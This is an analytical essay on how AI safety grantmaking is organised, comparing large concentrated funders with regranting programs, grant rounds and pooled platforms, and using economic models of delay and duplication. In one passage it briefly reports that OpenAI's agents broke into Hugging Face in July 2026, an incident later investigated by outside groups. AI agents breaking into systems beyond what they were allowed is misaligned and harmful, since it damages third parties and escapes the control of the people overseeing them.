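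How the funder grew may matter more than how fast. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made in its work on global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Three recent ones, to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, total about $300 million, well above its AI safety commitments for all of 2024. Giving more to each grantee is the easiest way to move more money per grantmaker. An extra $1 billion a year takes about 33 new grantmakers if each moves $30 million, but only ten if each moves $100 million. A funder that is short of staff and in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to favor large grants to teams it already knows. These grants may be excellent, but this kind of speed does little for new groups with unfamiliar ideas.

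Experienced teams are probably the best judges of big grants. Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, has seen how they turned out, and hears things about grantees that never become public. A new foundation would make worse decisions at first and might have to hire its senior people away from existing funders. It could also pay for work that another funder had already covered. The adviser who wants several funders of Coefficient Giving's size concedes most of this, but he argues that the drawbacks are temporary and that no single organization suits every kind of grant, since a $100 million commitment and a $100,000 first grant need different amounts of checking and different deadlines.

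Short timelines make it harder to defend concentrated funding as temporary. If a new foundation needs eighteen months to hire a team and learn the field, it will do little good with two years left. Expanding funders that already have staff and a record, such as Longview, AISTOF and Macroscopic, avoids much of that delay, but they would still compete with Coefficient Giving for the same few experienced grantmakers.

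## Fast funding by many independent deciders

A donor who can't hire enough experienced grantmakers can give budgets to people who already have other jobs. Several AI safety programs do this. They are the natural test of the fourth premise in the argument from urgency, which is that no pluralistic arrangement is as fast as a few well-informed funders. Programs that let each person spend a budget alone are much faster than those that collect many people's opinions in a grant round.

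### One person with a budget

Regranting is the simplest version, because the people who receive budgets can approve grants without asking anyone else. A regrantor often already knows the applicant's work, so the investigation can be as short as a phone call. After that, only the legal checks and the payment remain.

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, brought regranting to prominence in AI safety in 2022. When FTX collapsed that November, every regrantor lost their budget at once, and some grantees never received the money the fund had promised. Having many people choose grants did not protect grantees, because all the regrantors depended on the same company.

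The quality of the grants is harder to judge. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) asked for examples of harmful grants because he sensed that the field was entering another period of freewheeling regranting. The first few replies named none. Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, thought the major errors were things people had failed to do. Young's own example was that nobody had paid for an investigation of FTX's founder.

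Manifund's publicly named regrantors can each fund a proposal on its website within days, because no other regrantor has to agree. Most of these grants are small. Manifund lists regrantors' largest grants of 2025, and many are between $10,000 and $25,000. One regrantor's largest was $100. But a few thousand dollars can matter a great deal to a student choosing between a summer of research and a job elsewhere.

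SFF's speculation grants use the same idea within a slower process. A project that receives one can start spending before the main round decides, and it usually gets a full evaluation in that round. Recommenders can add an application that no speculator backed, but then they have to evaluate it themselves. So a single enthusiastic speculator can get a project both early money and a place in the round, while a project that no speculator backs usually gets neither.

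Lightcone Commons has a similar role, called the direct grantor, with an explicit rule for repayment. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 today and the next round allocates $60,000 to it, $10,000 of that refills the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $50,000. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller. The donor who provides the budget can review each grant before it goes out, ask the platform's staff to run through a checklist, or let the grantor act alone.

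This rule directs more money to grantors whose choices are judged well in review. A grantor who starts with $100,000, spends the whole budget every quarter and gets 80% of it back can make about $295,000 of grants in a year. One who gets back only 20% can make about $125,000. The review happens after payment, so it corrects mistakes without delaying grants.

But the rule also rewards grantors for guessing what the evaluators will like. A grantor who is right about an unusual project loses budget if the evaluators dismiss it, just like a grantor who is wrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs Commons, encourages donors to partly repay grantors whose choices narrowly missed the cut and to give more to those whose grants turn out well, which would help if donors do it.

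### Grant rounds with many evaluators

In the S-process, each recommender estimates how valuable an additional dollar would be to each project at every level of funding, rather than voting on whether to fund it. For example, the first $100,000 might pay for a group's only researcher, and the next $100,000 for a better office. Software then allocates each recommender's share of the money to the project where that person values the next dollar most, moving to other projects as the returns fall. The recommenders also meet to discuss their evaluations and, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, keep revising their numbers until the last meeting. Donors decide how much to defer to each recommender.

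A project therefore needs one strong supporter rather than a majority, which gives unusual ideas a better chance than a committee would. It also lets people who disagree take part in the same funding round. But the process takes longer, because none of the portfolio is settled until the last meeting.

Commons keeps most of this method. Donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the total project funding each supports. Suppose two donors have equal budgets, and one supports funding a project up to $100,000 while the other supports up to $150,000. They pay $50,000 each toward the first $100,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000, bringing that donor's total to $100,000. If the first donor's budget were three times as large as the second's, they would pay $75,000 and $25,000 of the first $100,000, respectively. The second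 donor would still pay the last $50,000, so each would pay $75,000 in total.

A cost-splitting rule matters for speed because donors without one have a reason to wait. As Lightcone Commons points out, a donor who goes last may find that others have already paid, which leaves more money for the projects that only this donor cares about. If everyone reasons this way, a project that several donors like can wait longer than one with a single possible backer. One large funder avoids this problem, and a cost-splitting rule gives many donors most of the same benefit.

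However, the round ends only when every donor has approved their final allocation. If one donor changes a budget, the split changes for the rest, and they can respond. Habryka thinks an endless cycle of revisions is very unlikely and says he would arrange a compromise or remove a donor if it happened. Donors don't have to agree about which projects are good, though, and none can block another's grant.

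Donors pay 5% on top of their grants, 2% to the evaluators and 3% to the platform. With two years left, losing 5% of the work a grant could fund is about as bad as a five-week delay.

### How long applicants wait

| Arrangement | Who has to agree | Time from application to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrant | One regrantor | Can be days |
| Commons direct grant | One grantor, sometimes the donor | 1 to 2 weeks (goal for future rounds) |
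| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | The fund's managers | Median of 29 days |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | About five evaluators and the donors | Up to 60 days (goal) |
| Commons round | All participating donors | 2 to 5 months |
| SFF main round, 2026 | Twelve recommenders and two donors | At least 3 months |

Applicants who met the first Commons deadline, August 23, could expect an answer by October 23 and payment within about a month after that. Anyone who applied a day late would wait until late January for an answer. A decision therefore takes two to five months, or three and a half on average if applications arrive evenly.

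Lightcone Commons had decided its first round by November 14, at most about three weeks after the October date. Donors have two months to send the money after committing to their grants, so payments could continue into January. Habryka had expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Manifund's November estimate for Commons in 2026 was $45 million, even though the second round isn't due until January 2027. Either the first round grew a lot or the estimate includes money for later rounds.

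SFF's 2026 round was no quicker. Applications closed on April 22, according to Shapira, one of the recommenders, in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026). Three months later, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026), another recommender, Zvi Mowshowitz, still described the round's total as something to come. He complained that the process moved fairly slowly while events were speeding up.

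Lightspeed Grants, an earlier program from the organization behind Commons, tried to make funding rounds faster. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* asked for an application that took only an hour or two, much as the Fast Grants program had kept its forms short during COVID-19. Lightspeed received about 600 requests totaling around $150 million and recommended $9.62 million, or about 6% of that. One person who evaluated the requests had found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met his usual standard, so some good applicants were quickly turned down, and a faster process couldn't have helped them.

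The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pooled donations and had several managers to assess applications, had a different problem. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, with a median response time of 29 days. It accepted 37% of applications, so it must have handled roughly 870, or about 55 a month, which is a lot for a small team. Half of the applicants waited longer than 29 days, and the median doesn't show how much longer, which someone deciding whether to leave a job needs to know. The average grant was about $37,000, which a regrantor can approve in days.

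Many of these times are no shorter than those of large funders. Suppose transformative AI is two years away and a centralized process takes two months, as Coefficient Giving's often does. To break even, its grants could be 7% worse than those from a Commons round that takes three and a half months, but would have to be 7% better than direct grants that take two weeks. So whether short timelines favor the large funder depends on which pluralistic arrangement it is compared with.

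### Finding the funder who says yes

Applicants can wait a long time for money even when each funder decides quickly. Suppose each funder takes two weeks to decide and has a 20% chance of saying yes. An applicant who approaches them one at a time will need five attempts, or ten weeks, on average. Applying to ten at once gives an 89% chance that at least one says yes after two weeks, but it means writing ten applications.

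The burden on applicants is a serious weakness of having many separate funders. Lightcone Commons says that applicants often have to approach dozens of funders and rework the proposal for each, and that the average charitable application takes more than six months to process. It has an obvious interest in making the alternatives look bad and gives no source for the six months, but the complaint about repeated applications is plausible.

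Its remedy is the shared application. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* explains that even direct grantors can see it by default. Commons also imported recent applications from the LTFF and Manifund for its first round. Evaluators can recommend a group that never applied.

The 89% figure holds only if the ten funders judge independently. If they all follow the same person's opinion, ten applications have the same 20% chance as one. Independent judgment also gives a harmful project a good chance of finding a backer, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

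### Nine minutes per application

Evaluators with other jobs have little time for each proposal. After SFF filtered out applications without an initial endorsement, its 2026 round still had more than 200, and it expected each recommender to spend 30 hours on the round. That leaves less than nine minutes per application, even with no meetings. thezvi has always spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt badly short of time. He had already written in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on heuristics.

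The sums make this more worrying. If all twelve recommenders had kept to 30 hours, they would have allocated about $175,000 per hour of work. Relying on heuristics also probably helps teams the recommenders already know, so rushed evaluators may favor familiar groups much as a rushed large funder does.

New evaluators at Commons need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started, then at least 20 to 30 hours for each round. Evaluators don't have to look at every application, and thezvi planned to skip projects outside his main interests. This lets specialists examine fewer proposals more closely, but a project in a field that no evaluator knows well may get only a first look from the platform's screening team.

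### Larger grants

Only a small part of the field's money is given out through these methods. SFF, Commons, Manifund and the LTFF's successor together expect to give about $121 million in 2026, or 7% of the total for the thirteen funders. The LTFF's giving fell from about $9 million a year in 2022–23 to $1.2 million in 2025. Applicants can't rely on a fast funder if it may have little money the following year.

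Whether regranting could handle far more money depends mostly on the size of each regrantor's budget. At $500,000 per person, distributing $1 billion a year would take 2,000 regrantors. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do AI safety grantmaking. At $5 million per person, it would take 200 regrantors, and the field might find that many among its senior researchers and founders. But someone with $5 million to give away and a full-time job would have to make larger grants, investigate each one less, or cut back on the job.

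A single grant of $30 million would be a bigger problem, since it would have exceeded the total that Habryka expected the first Commons round to distribute. Coefficient Giving's three-year grant to Epoch AI is larger than SFF's entire main round for 2026. Several donors could split a grant of that size, but they would first want to know whether the organization could manage the money. At the standard rate, the evaluators' fee on $30 million would be $600,000, enough to pay for a thorough investigation. Evaluators would have more trouble finding the time, since most have other work and the round gives them about two months.

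Evaluators with 30 hours per round also have little time for active grantmaking, which Hazell describes as part of the job. Direct grantors are better placed to do this, since they can get to know a group before funding it. They could also fund a new organization's first few months while a larger funder investigates, so the founders can start work without waiting for the large grant.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money may take years to give away because the field has too few grantmakers. 80,000 Hours isn't a neutral judge, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is trying to hire grantmakers. But if the warning is right, it is also a reason to delegate to part-time regrantors, who wouldn't have to leave their current jobs.

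### How independent are the deciders?

Much of the money behind these programs comes from the same two people. Tallinn and Moskovitz, the only donors in SFF's main 2026 round, also accounted for about $15 million of the $24 million tentatively on offer when Commons launched its first round. Tallinn was also the main donor to Lightspeed Grants. If either lost interest in AI safety, the dozens of people who decide independently what to fund would have much less to spend.

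Their wealth may also rise and fall together. Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to Shapira, and Chen suspects that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI. A crash in the value of AI companies could therefore shrink many budgets at once. A commenter on Chen's questions suggested this might be fine, because funding would be worth much less in that world. But a crash would probably also mean longer timelines, leaving more years in which grants could help.

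The deciders overlap too. Caleb Parikh, one of the first Commons evaluators, ran two of the funds that planned to put money into the round. Habryka, who had worked on grantmaking for SFF, the LTFF and Lightspeed, runs the platform and evaluates its applications. thezvi joined as an evaluator after four SFF rounds. Two of the seven evaluators confirmed at launch came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

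Commons encourages its evaluators to read and challenge each other's assessments. This should catch simple mistakes, such as a wrong fact about a team's budget, but it can also make their opinions converge before anyone has committed money.

Still, these people's choices vary more than their shared donors might suggest. Tallinn has recruited people with quite different worldviews, and his grants have supported longevity research and advocacy for the legal rights of rivers as well as AI safety. SFF's 2026 round had one track for protecting human freedom and another for fairness, each with its own three recommenders. By giving through SFF and Commons, Moskovitz may also fund projects that Coefficient Giving's staff would reject. thezvi argues that ordinary regranting organizations, which pass on other people's donations, tend to be bureaucratic and make correlated mistakes. He takes part in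 the alternative, so his comparison isn't neutral, but a system in which one enthusiastic evaluator can get a project funded should miss fewer unusual projects.

Social ties can also weaken independence. Young had heard that regranting caused groups of friends to perform for regrantors, and that one regrantor gave money to people they found attractive. These stories are secondhand, but the risk they describe is predictable when one person can fund an acquaintance without anyone else's approval. Young wants more robust reporting of conflicts of interest. Publishing regrantors' names, as Manifund does, makes it easier to notice when someone funds a friend, but it also makes it easier for people seeking money to identify regrantors and try to impress them.

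## Wrong strategic bets when little time is left to correct them

A strategic error can waste many grants, while favoring a friend or misjudging a single project wastes only one. A funder may wrongly decide that one line of research matters most, or that political advocacy isn't worth funding, and then make dozens of decisions on that basis. On short timelines, the harm from such errors could outweigh the speed gained by having only a few decision-makers, because a funder learns that a strategy was wrong only after it has spent the money and seen the results, when little time may be left to correct it.

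### How long a mistake lasts

Suppose a funder's strategy has a 40% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the funder finds out after eighteen months and switches at once to a strategy that works. On average, the funder loses 7.2 months of useful work, which is 30% of the time left if two years remain but only 6% if ten remain. The critics are therefore right that the same mistake takes up a larger share of the remaining time when timelines are short.

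However, the share of the remaining time lost to delay grows in the same proportion. Whether two years are left or ten, a process that takes five months longer would have to cut the chance of a wrong strategy from 40% to about 12% to make up for the delay. With only one year left, the slower process would do worse even if it never chose a wrong strategy, because a mistake can't last longer than the time left.

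The critics have a better case if the second strategy can fail too. With ten years left, the funder can start seven strategies, eighteen months apart. If each has a 40% chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are wrong is about 0.2%. With two years left, it can start only two, and the chance that both are wrong is 16%. For anyone who thinks the field needs at least one approach that works, that risk matters more than the average number of useful months. Trying several approaches at once would reduce the risk, but a single large funder can do that too.

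Recent grants show how few chances a funder may have to correct a bad bet. Coefficient Giving plans to give Redwood Research, a technical safety group, more than $70 million over two years, and its renewed grant to Epoch AI lasts three years. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2031, Epoch's grant will come up for renewal once before then. If it arrives in two years, the funder will have no scheduled chance to reconsider either grant. The funder can act between renewals, but adding money is easier than taking it back. Redwood had received $36 million in November 2025, according to Semafor, and the larger commitment followed within a year. Canceling the first grant that quickly would have broken a promise to people who had planned around it.

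### One judgment behind many grants

If 100 grants each have a 20% chance of failing, independently of one another, about 20 will fail, and there is almost no chance that 40 will. But if all 100 depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they will all survive or all fail together. The expected number of failures is 20 in both cases, but the shared assumption creates a 20% chance that the field is left with nothing.

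Coefficient Giving's slow start on technical safety affected the whole area of work. In its appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving wrote that it had been slow to act on its belief that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that AISTOF had been funding such research independently. But AISTOF could only partly make up for the mistake, because it has raised a little over $30 million since 2023, while Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants grew by $111 million in a single year once it changed course.

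Favaloro, who worked on those grants, gave a more practical explanation. The team had trouble hiring technical grantmakers, and when it looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. The cause may have been a shortage of staff more than a mistaken belief, but one organization's hiring problem still held back much of the field.

A donor's preferences can have an even wider effect. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) introduces a podcast in which Habryka claims that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024. According to Habryka, this sharply limited what Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could fund, because a project had to be *obviously* safe for the donor's reputation, not just safe. Habryka had a personal stake, since he believed his own organization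 could no longer get the money.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's team on AI governance and policy, had already answered similar complaints in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He confirmed that Good Ventures didn't see itself as the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy, but said that his team regularly recommended right-of-center projects to other donors. Staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough, and they had never settled these disagreements by majority vote. He thought the real shortage was of promising projects, because millions of dollars were available for right-of-center work but years of searching had turned up only a few good opportunities.

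A critic replied that the staff's estimates would drift toward the donor's opinions, because repeated disagreement with a main donor puts the relationship at risk. If that's true, internal debate will be weakest on the questions the donor feels strongly about. The claim is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it because they don't see the grants that staff decide not to propose.

### Proposals that nobody writes

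Grantees can spread a main funder's mistakes by trying to predict its views. The adviser who wants several funders of Coefficient Giving's size has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. If they expect it to be unimpressed, they may never write a proposal. The funder then sees few proposals of that kind and can reasonably conclude that there aren't many good ones.

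This makes the funders' reports of a shortage hard to interpret. Favaloro's team and lukeprog's team looked for neglected projects and found few. Good projects may have been rare, or founders may have stopped preparing the ones they expected the main funder to reject. A second funder of similar size with different views could help show which explanation is right by announcing what it wanted and seeing what applications arrived over the next year. lukeprog took a smaller step by encouraging founders of right-of-center groups to apply, without promising them funding.

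Some grantees do speak freely about AI companies, though criticizing a company is much easier than criticizing the funder who pays your salary. lukeprog posted a colleague's list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had publicly criticized leading AI companies, but two of the writers on it turned out to have no funding from Open Philanthropy.

Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees also try to get only a minority of their money from any one source. That gives them some freedom to disagree with a funder, as long as other donors have enough to give. To keep Coefficient Giving's share below half, a group that receives $70 million from it would need more than $70 million from everyone else, and SFF expects to give only $64 million to all its grantees in 2026.

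### Research and advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe makes the most detailed accusation of a shared bias. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws until it ran out of money in 2025. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimates that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate and thinks the ratio should be reversed. He blames the funders, whose grantmakers mostly come from research and judge proposals informally. Using public profiles of grantmaking staff at five funders, he counted the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with political expertise.

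The count is rough. Only one person clearly qualified as a political expert, and the other four came from adding up partial credits for fifteen people. Some recent graduates counted as researchers. Green-Lowe also had an interest in the result, because most of these funders had turned his group down. Even if the count is right, grantmakers with research backgrounds could favor research because it's the better investment.

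The funders gave other reasons for their decisions. Open Philanthropy doubted the group's political aptitude and thought its lobbying record wasn't strong enough. It also held lobbying organizations to a higher standard because their less favorable tax treatment makes donations to them scarce. Longview had more promising policy projects than its donors could pay for. A former employee of the Center still thinks funders demand too much of advocacy groups, but came to give more weight to the Center's own mistakes, especially hiring too quickly. lukeprog argued more generally that most concrete progress on AI risk had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and that public argument was only a small part of the work.

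Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and the LTFF all declined to fund the Center, while SFF, where one enthusiastic recommender can be enough, had backed it more than once. This suggests that five funders can provide fewer than five independent judgments, though it doesn't establish that the funders were wrong about the Center. If new funders hire from the same 30 to 60 people whom Hazell counts as AI safety grantmakers, they may well repeat the existing funders' mistakes.

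Congress has since become far more interested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and lawmakers began asking for meetings. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi relays a story from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Soares had arranged to see one representative, but about six came through the room with urgent questions.

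Green-Lowe's group had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and those contacts would probably be useful now. If funders decide today they undervalued advocacy, a replacement group will need time to hire people and earn trust. But one incident seems to have done more in a few weeks than years of lobbying, so more advocacy funding in 2024 might have changed little.

### OpenAI and Resolution

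Some bets take so long to judge that a funder can't correct them. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna and Moskovitz gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit through their foundation in 2017, before it was obvious that AI companies would make money. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Neither the couple nor the foundation owns a stake in the company.

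Critics say the grant gave OpenAI money and respectability, and that OpenAI went on to speed up the AI race. A common defense is that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. If so, the $30 million did little harm or good, and the main benefit was the board seat. People still disagree about what the seat achieved.

The argument is still unsettled after nine years, so eighteen months is far too optimistic an estimate of when a bet like this will show results. A funder who makes such a bet with five years left has to find the mistake before paying. That is a reason to hear from people who disagree, though the funder doesn't have to give them a vote or wait until they agree.

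Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution is a large early bet, and its result is not yet known. The sum is nearly as much as the funder committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding combined in 2024. In August 2026, *Open Thread 445* on Astral Codex Ten described Resolution as very new, with close to 30 staff, so the funding comes to more than $5 million per person. Resolution wants to combine AI systems that do alignment research with a deep theoretical understanding of the problem, and it argues that this requires a large organization with a lot of computing power.

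Resolution intends to spread its money over a portfolio of research bets and to celebrate negative results, which should make failed bets easier to abandon. This is a hedge, but all the bets have the same leadership and rest on some of the same beliefs, such as the belief that AI systems can do a useful part of alignment research. Resolution has also merged with Timaeus, another research organization, so two groups that might have disagreed about what to try next now have to settle on one plan.

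A coalition led by Britain's AI Security Institute has spread its money much more widely. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the coalition's fund at £27 million for some 60 alignment projects, or about £450,000 each. At $1.35 to the pound, the Resolution grant would pay for roughly 260 projects of that size. A single bad idea would be unlikely to make them all fail. But if Resolution is right that the work needs a large organization, they may all be too small, which would also be a correlated error.

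### When the money itself disappears

A funder with good judgment about AI safety can still collapse and harm its grantees. The FTX Future Fund was less than a year old when FTX collapsed, and some grantees who had already been paid had to worry that FTX's creditors would want the money back. The collapse also damaged the wider effective altruism movement, because FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had championed it. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes a movement that is still reckoning with his downfall.

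The risk of a main funder collapsing doesn't clearly grow as timelines shorten. If the funder has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance is about 10% over two years and 40% over ten. With only one year left, a collapse is less likely, but it would do more harm because the field would have no time to find another donor. These two effects roughly cancel, so a field should want several sources of money on any timeline.

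On figures from late 2025, today's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, could have lost their entire stake in Anthropic with little effect on their total funds. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the assets of Good Ventures at about $10 billion. The Anthropic stake, which the couple had moved into a nonprofit vehicle partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, was worth an estimated $500 million, or about 2% of the total. Their exposure to a fall in the value of AI companies may be greater than that, because the stake's share of the total has probably grown along with Anthropic, and much of Moskovitz's wealth came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is spending heavily on AI.

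The expected new money is much less secure. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving mainly funds, valued those pledges at $37.8 billion when Anthropic was worth $380 billion. If Anthropic's value fell by 70%, the pledges would be worth about $11 billion. Seven new foundations might bring different opinions about what to fund, but a fall in Anthropic's value would shrink all their budgets at once.

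These donors would also have a stake in what their grantees find. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyze the attack on Hugging Face, and one of them, Redwood, did the work with Coefficient Giving's support. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies. If shareholders in Anthropic or OpenAI pay for the next investigation, they may want the truth and still find some conclusions easier to believe than others. Adding more donors with the same stake wouldn't correct for this.

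### What one funder can do better

Having many funders doesn't guarantee that a variety of approaches get funded. Suppose ten funders have $10 million each and five research approaches to choose from. If each backs its favorite and eight have the same favorite, that approach gets 80% of the money and at least two approaches get nothing. A single funder with $100 million can see which approaches are unfunded and support them. Coefficient Giving does something like this when it hedges across timelines. Independent funders could also divide the approaches among themselves, but some would have to back approaches that aren't their favorites.

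A funder with strong views can also back work that most people would reject. Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Semafor that its interest in AI risk seemed weird to others ten years ago, and that its early bets have turned out very well. He is judging his own organization, whose early bets also included the OpenAI grant. But he has a point about Redwood, which he says would clearly not exist without philanthropy. A process that needed broad agreement might never have funded that kind of work.

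Short timelines also leave fewer approaches to hedge across. If only three of ten approaches could produce results in time, splitting the money equally among all ten would spend 70% of it on work that arrives too late. A single funder with this forecast would drop the other seven approaches, and so would ten careful funders who shared it. But if the money depends on a single funder and that funder is wrong about the time left, all seven lose their support together.

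### Harmful projects and the unilateralist's curse

Some projects cause harm. A clumsy campaign might turn one political party against AI safety, or a research group might publish something that makes dangerous systems easier to build. When there are several funders, such a project can go ahead if any one of them wrongly approves it. If each funder independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse with more funders. With forty, roughly the number of people who make SFF's speculation grants, the chance would be 87%.

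The last figure is too high for SFF, whose speculators hear much of the same information and have small budgets. But a small grant is enough to start some harmful projects, and short timelines may leave no time to repair the damage. The curse depends on funders judging independently, which also protects a field from shared blind spots. If all ten funders thought alike, the harmful project's chance of being funded would fall back to 5%, but a good project that they all misunderstood would have no other source of funding.

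The adviser who heard grantees wondering about Coefficient Giving's opinion takes this objection seriously. He expects fewer than fifteen large funders, not hundreds, and thinks that a handful who compare notes are barely acting unilaterally. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends sharing information and giving weight to the group's judgment, not putting one person in charge. He adds that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. His firm and fund might gain from a field with more funders, but his reply holds up when put into numbers.

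Suppose a project can go ahead only if a second funder independently agrees that it isn't harmful. With ten funders, this rule cuts the chance that a harmful project gets through from 40% to 9%. With three funders, the chance is less than 1%, which is lower than with a single funder deciding alone. A second opinion might take only a phone call, so the rule needn't cause much delay. But the funders would have to discuss only harm, because if they also tell each other which projects look most promising, they may soon be funding the same ones.

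## Models of speed, error and the number of funders

Funders who decide separately don't always talk to each other, even though a phone call takes little effort. Each may hold back from a promising project because another might fund it, or two may pay for the same thing. Economists have studied this problem among firms.

### Delay and duplication

*Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay* (Bolton and Farrell, 1990) models two firms that could each enter a market with room for only one. Each firm knows its own cost of entering but not the other's, and they can't communicate. In each period, each firm either enters or waits, and the game ends as soon as either enters. A firm that enters alone makes a profit, but if both enter at the same time, both lose money.

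A firm with low costs has more to gain, so it enters sooner. The lower-cost firm therefore usually gets the market, even though nobody has compared the two. But if both firms have low costs, both enter quickly and one investment is wasted. If both have high costs, both hesitate, and the market may go unserved for a long time.

The alternative is a planner who knows nothing about either firm's costs and immediately picks one at random. The planner's only possible mistake is to choose the expensive firm when the other is cheap.

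The notes *Bolton Farrell (1990)* (2010) work through a version with two possible costs. Each firm has a low cost L with probability q and a high cost H otherwise, and the market is worth V to society. If the firms must enter now or never, the average losses compared with a perfect choice are:

- two firms deciding separately: q² × L + (1 − q)² × (V − H)
- the uninformed planner: q × (1 − q) × (H − L)

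The first line adds the waste when both firms enter to the value lost when neither does. The second line is the extra cost of picking the wrong firm. The table uses invented amounts, in millions of dollars. The market is worth 100, and each cost is equally likely. A firm that enters alone earns 80 before costs, and if both enter, they earn 10 each.

| Possible costs | Can the firms wait? | Average loss, two firms | Average loss, planner |
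|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 60 | No | 15 | 10 |
| 20 or 60 | Yes, at no cost | 7.5 | 10 |
| 15 or 75 | No | 10 | 15 |
| 15 or 75 | Yes, at no cost | 4.4 | 15 |

With costs of 20 or 60, the planner does better than separate decisions only when the firms can't wait. With costs of 15 or 75, the firms' private information matters more, and separate decisions do better even when the firms can't wait. Bolton and Farrell's general result is that decentralization is desirable when there is little urgency or a great deal of private information, and strictly undesirable when a problem is urgent and private information matters less.

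Delay also trades off against duplication. If waiting carries no penalty and both firms have costs of 60, nobody enters for about two periods on average, and there is a one-in-six chance that both then enter together. If each firm instead entered with a 50% chance in each period after the first, the average wait would fall to 1.3 periods, but the chance of duplication would double to one in three.

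Separate funders coordinate worse in the model than they would in practice, because they can't communicate. Central decisions are also unrealistically fast, because the planner chooses without investigating, whereas a large funder's standard investigation takes one to three months. Duplication is less wasteful in research than in a market with room for one firm, since a second team working on the same question may catch the first team's mistakes.

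Bolton and Farrell also found that the coordination problem disappears as the number of firms becomes very large, provided everyone knows how costs are distributed. Each firm can then predict how many others will enter, and the right number enter immediately. AI safety funding is as concentrated as if it came from three equal funders, so it is nowhere near that limit. But a few large funders can talk to each other directly, which is more practical than finding thousands more funders.

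When funders can't agree on who should pay, someone else can break the tie without taking over the decision. Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, studied industry groups that choose a technical standard by holding out until one side gives up. Holding out tends to select better proposals but takes time, and an immediate random choice can be better or worse than holding out. A neutral person with no special knowledge can improve on both by breaking deadlocks. For example, two donors who each want the other to fund a project could agree that, if neither has given in after two weeks, an administrator will toss a coin, which wouldn't require any knowledge of AI.

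### Which condition AI safety meets

If transformative AI is two years away, many AI safety grants are urgent in Bolton and Farrell's sense. It is harder to say how much private information matters, and this probably varies by type of grant.

A large funder already has most of the information relevant to renewing an established group's grant. If two such groups could both do a job reasonably well, picking one immediately may be better than waiting for everyone's opinion. The model's support for central decisions is therefore strongest for large grants to known organizations.

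First grants are different because a former teacher or colleague may know that an unknown researcher is exceptional, or that an impressive applicant never finishes anything. A distant grantmaker often can't act on that knowledge quickly, because they would first have to find out how much to trust the recommendation. So even an urgent decision can be better made by someone who knows the applicant and has a budget.

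However, much of the uncertainty in AI safety is shared rather than private, since nobody knows which approaches to alignment will work. A hundred equally ignorant funders have no informational advantage over one, so Bolton and Farrell's model gives no reason to prefer them. Any case for several funders must then come from spreading the risk of a wrong guess.

### Deadlines and delegation

A deadline can also favor delegation. *Mechanism Design with Limited Communication* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2008) models the head of an organization and two workers who make different parts of one product. Each worker knows their own costs exactly. Reading and writing messages takes time, and production must begin by a fixed date, so the workers can't tell the head everything they know.

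By the deadline, the head has only a rough idea of each worker's costs, so the head's orders can reflect only that. Workers who choose their own output can adjust it to their exact costs as well as to the messages they have received. Mookherjee and Tsumagari proved that the best arrangement always leaves production decisions entirely to the workers. They confirmed this in the published version, *Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints* (2014), where central production decisions are strictly worse.

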